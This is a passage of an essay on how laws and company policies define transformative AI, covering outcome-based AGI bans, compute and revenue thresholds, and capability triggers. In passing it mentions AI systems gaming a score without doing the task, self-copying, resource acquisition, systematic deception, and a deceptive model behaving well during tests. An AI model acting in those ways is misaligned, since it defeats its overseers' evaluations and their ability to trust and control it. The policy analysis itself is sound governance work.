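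The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had the opposite problem. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send a nuclear warhead part of the way round the Earth and bring it down before it completed a full circle, so strictly speaking the warhead was never in orbit. Weapons designers had found a way to defeat the treaty's purpose while complying with its wording, which technical progress had not made obsolete.

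Maas calls this problem *governance misspecification*, in which a legal term stands in for a goal but is a poor substitute for it, or becomes one later. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* connects the idea with AI safety research, where "specification" is the problem of defining what a system is supposed to do. An AI trained to maximise a score may find a way to raise it without doing the task, and a company may similarly find a way to comply with a badly written rule without serving its purpose.

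A law that applied to AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution would avoid both failures. It would contain no numerical threshold that progress could make obsolete, and developers could not use technical workarounds to evade it while still causing those effects. But because it would depend on the effects themselves, nobody could apply it until they had occurred, which would be too late.

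### The argument against banning AGI by its outcome

A 2025 dispute about how to ban AGI centered on the same difficulty. Some campaigners wanted an international ban on AGI, which they defined as anything AI companies might develop that could lead to human extinction. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a lawyer objected that such a ban could take effect only after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

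This is too strong as stated. The campaigners' wording refers to what AI *could* do, and laws often prohibit creating a risk even if no harm follows, so a court could in principle stop a company from building something likely to kill everyone. But someone would have to prove the risk, and experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The ban would depend on which experts the court believed. Definitions of transformative AI based on its "potential" would have the same problem.

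The lawyer was answering tsvibt, who had asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) whether a fuzzy definition would matter, given that the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. The lawyer replied that courts can tolerate mistakes about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, because a wrong verdict is tragic but does not end civilisation. The lawyer also argued that people stay well away from conduct that might bring a prison sentence. But a ban on AGI would more likely resemble product safety law, where the usual penalty is a fine, and companies would work as close to the line as their lawyers allowed. Multinationals do this with tax, and the lawyer guesses that they avoid perhaps 80% of what the law intends them to pay.

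The post presents the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which includes social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, as a warning. Companies may not sell or use such systems, but they may still develop them internally, and the punishment is mostly a fine. The lawyer goes too far in saying that the prohibitions apply only once the harm is measurable, since the ban on manipulative systems, for instance, also covers harm that is reasonably likely. Still, the list would do nothing about a system that was dangerous inside the laboratory.

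The lawyer would instead prohibit measurable steps on the way to the catastrophe and make companies liable for taking them, regardless of intent. Other fields already have such rules. For example, regulators can fine a company under European data protection law for poor security even if nobody has broken in. For AI, the prohibited steps might be developing a system that can copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically. The lawyer offers these only as illustrations.

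The post uses nuclear agreements as its model, with limits such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, a ban on tests of any yield, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. These limits are less clear-cut than the post suggests. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium amounts to judge whether enough material for a bomb could have gone missing, the missile limits belong to a voluntary export arrangement, and the treaty banning all tests has never entered into force. The larger difference between nuclear and AI limits is that inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no such way to measure an AI system's tendency to deceive, and a system with that tendency may behave well during the test.

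One reply, in *Most "AGI ban" proposals define AGI by outcome*, was that a campaign slogan doesn't need the details of a statute. The American ban on "assault weapons" also restricted magazines able to hold more than ten rounds, but campaigners didn't have to include that limit in their slogans. The lawyer agreed that campaigns should talk about extinction, and thought the trouble started with lawmakers and regulators. This distinction seems right. "Transformative AI" can describe a policy's purpose, provided that someone else sets a concrete legal threshold like the ten-round limit.

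### What rules in force measure instead

Regulators and AI companies have mostly chosen things that somebody can measure before a model reaches the public.

| Rule | What triggers it | Can anyone tell before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 FLOP in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Yes, often before training ends |
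| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10^26 operations in training, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes |
| Anthropic's safety policy, threshold for AI research | A sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development | Sometimes, if the company uses the model internally first |
| OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, top level for self-improvement | A research agent better than human scientists, or several months of progress at five times the speed of 2024 | The first part, yes; the second, only after internal use |
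| A hypothetical law using Definition #1 | A transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | No |

**Training compute** is the easiest to check, because a developer has to plan and pay for it. The EU Act uses it as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and uses these in turn as a proxy for possible harm to society. Either proxy can fail. Maas calls compute a potentially unstable proxy because it may not reliably correspond to the capabilities that worry people.

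If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched in a little over two years by one that takes 10^25, which would fall below California's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips will let more companies cross that threshold with unremarkable models, as ordinary computers once crossed the export limit. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models while covering unremarkable ones. Training compute also doesn't measure what developers add afterwards, such as the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

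The EU AI Act lets officials consider a model's effects to a limited extent. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the list after considering factors such as how many business users it has. The number of users is a rough measure of a model's effects, but it is available only once the model is on the market.

The comparison with the "most advanced" models creates another gap. Maas observes that under relative definitions like this one, a model can drop out of the category merely because newer models have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

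**Developer size** is instead a proxy for the ability to bear the cost of compliance. California's revenue limit spares small firms, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The limit does not measure danger. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale would have almost no revenue, but it could still train one of the most capable models in the world. Since 2026, California's act has required the state's Department of Technology to review such definitions and recommend changes each year, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. The export controls of the 1990s suggest that the definitions will need to change.

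A federal bill also uses size to determine whom it covers. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from "large frontier" developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

**Capability thresholds** in company policies come closer to what people fear. Maas considers static thresholds of this kind less likely to go out of date than indirect measures such as compute, though he warns that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Their weakness is that the same company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and decides how to respond.

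Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because it is based on an effect, though a small and local one. The company can observe the pace of its own work within months, long before the economy changes. But the result can be ambiguous. METR's central estimate in October 2026 fell just short of a doubling, with a margin of error wide enough to include one. The result also depends on which earlier period counts as normal. Because the doubling must be sustained, confirming it takes longer. If that takes six months, the company will by then have made a year's progress at the old pace.

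AI's effect on society can also be smaller or larger than a doubling inside one company would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect hospitals and factories to adopt AI at much the same pace whatever happened in the laboratory. An AI that could design a pathogen might reach the market without having sped up anybody's research, which is why companies have separate thresholds for biological and cyber abilities.

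OpenAI's 2025 framework defines its top level for self-improvement with two tests, one for an ability and one for its result, and meeting either is enough. The ability test may give a warning, and the result test catches a system whose abilities the evaluators missed. Karnofsky's Definition #2 combines the two kinds of test in a similar way.

### Whether any law defines the term

No statute appears to define "transformative AI". Governments often call AI transformative in strategies and speeches, but they use the word loosely and set no threshold. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions, found that existing and proposed laws almost always use a variant of one of four definitions of AI, one of which comes from an American defence act.

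*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft federal law from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that preceded the House bill, defines AI by what it does, such as performing tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or by its likeness to people, such as systems designed "to think or act like a human". Its wording closely follows the defence act for 2019. American lawmakers thus still describe AI partly by its likeness to humans, which Karnofsky deliberately left out.

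Some guidance advises legislators to avoid such definitions altogether. Guidance on the Oregon Legislature's website recommends writing laws about how people use AI instead of about the technology, checking first whether an existing law already applies, and taking care before copying another state's terms. Regulating use works well when a harm has an identifiable user, such as an employer who discriminates, but less well when a model is dangerous before anyone uses it or when a change results from millions of lawful uses.

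For changes of that last kind, a law based on effects might work better than one based on a system's properties. It could not prevent the change, but it could start the response automatically. In the United States, extended unemployment benefits already begin when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A legislature could similarly pass a law that raises taxes on capital, or begins payments to households, if workers' share of national income falls by ten percentage points. The law wouldn't have to mention AI or establish what caused the fall, and statisticians already publish the figure every year.
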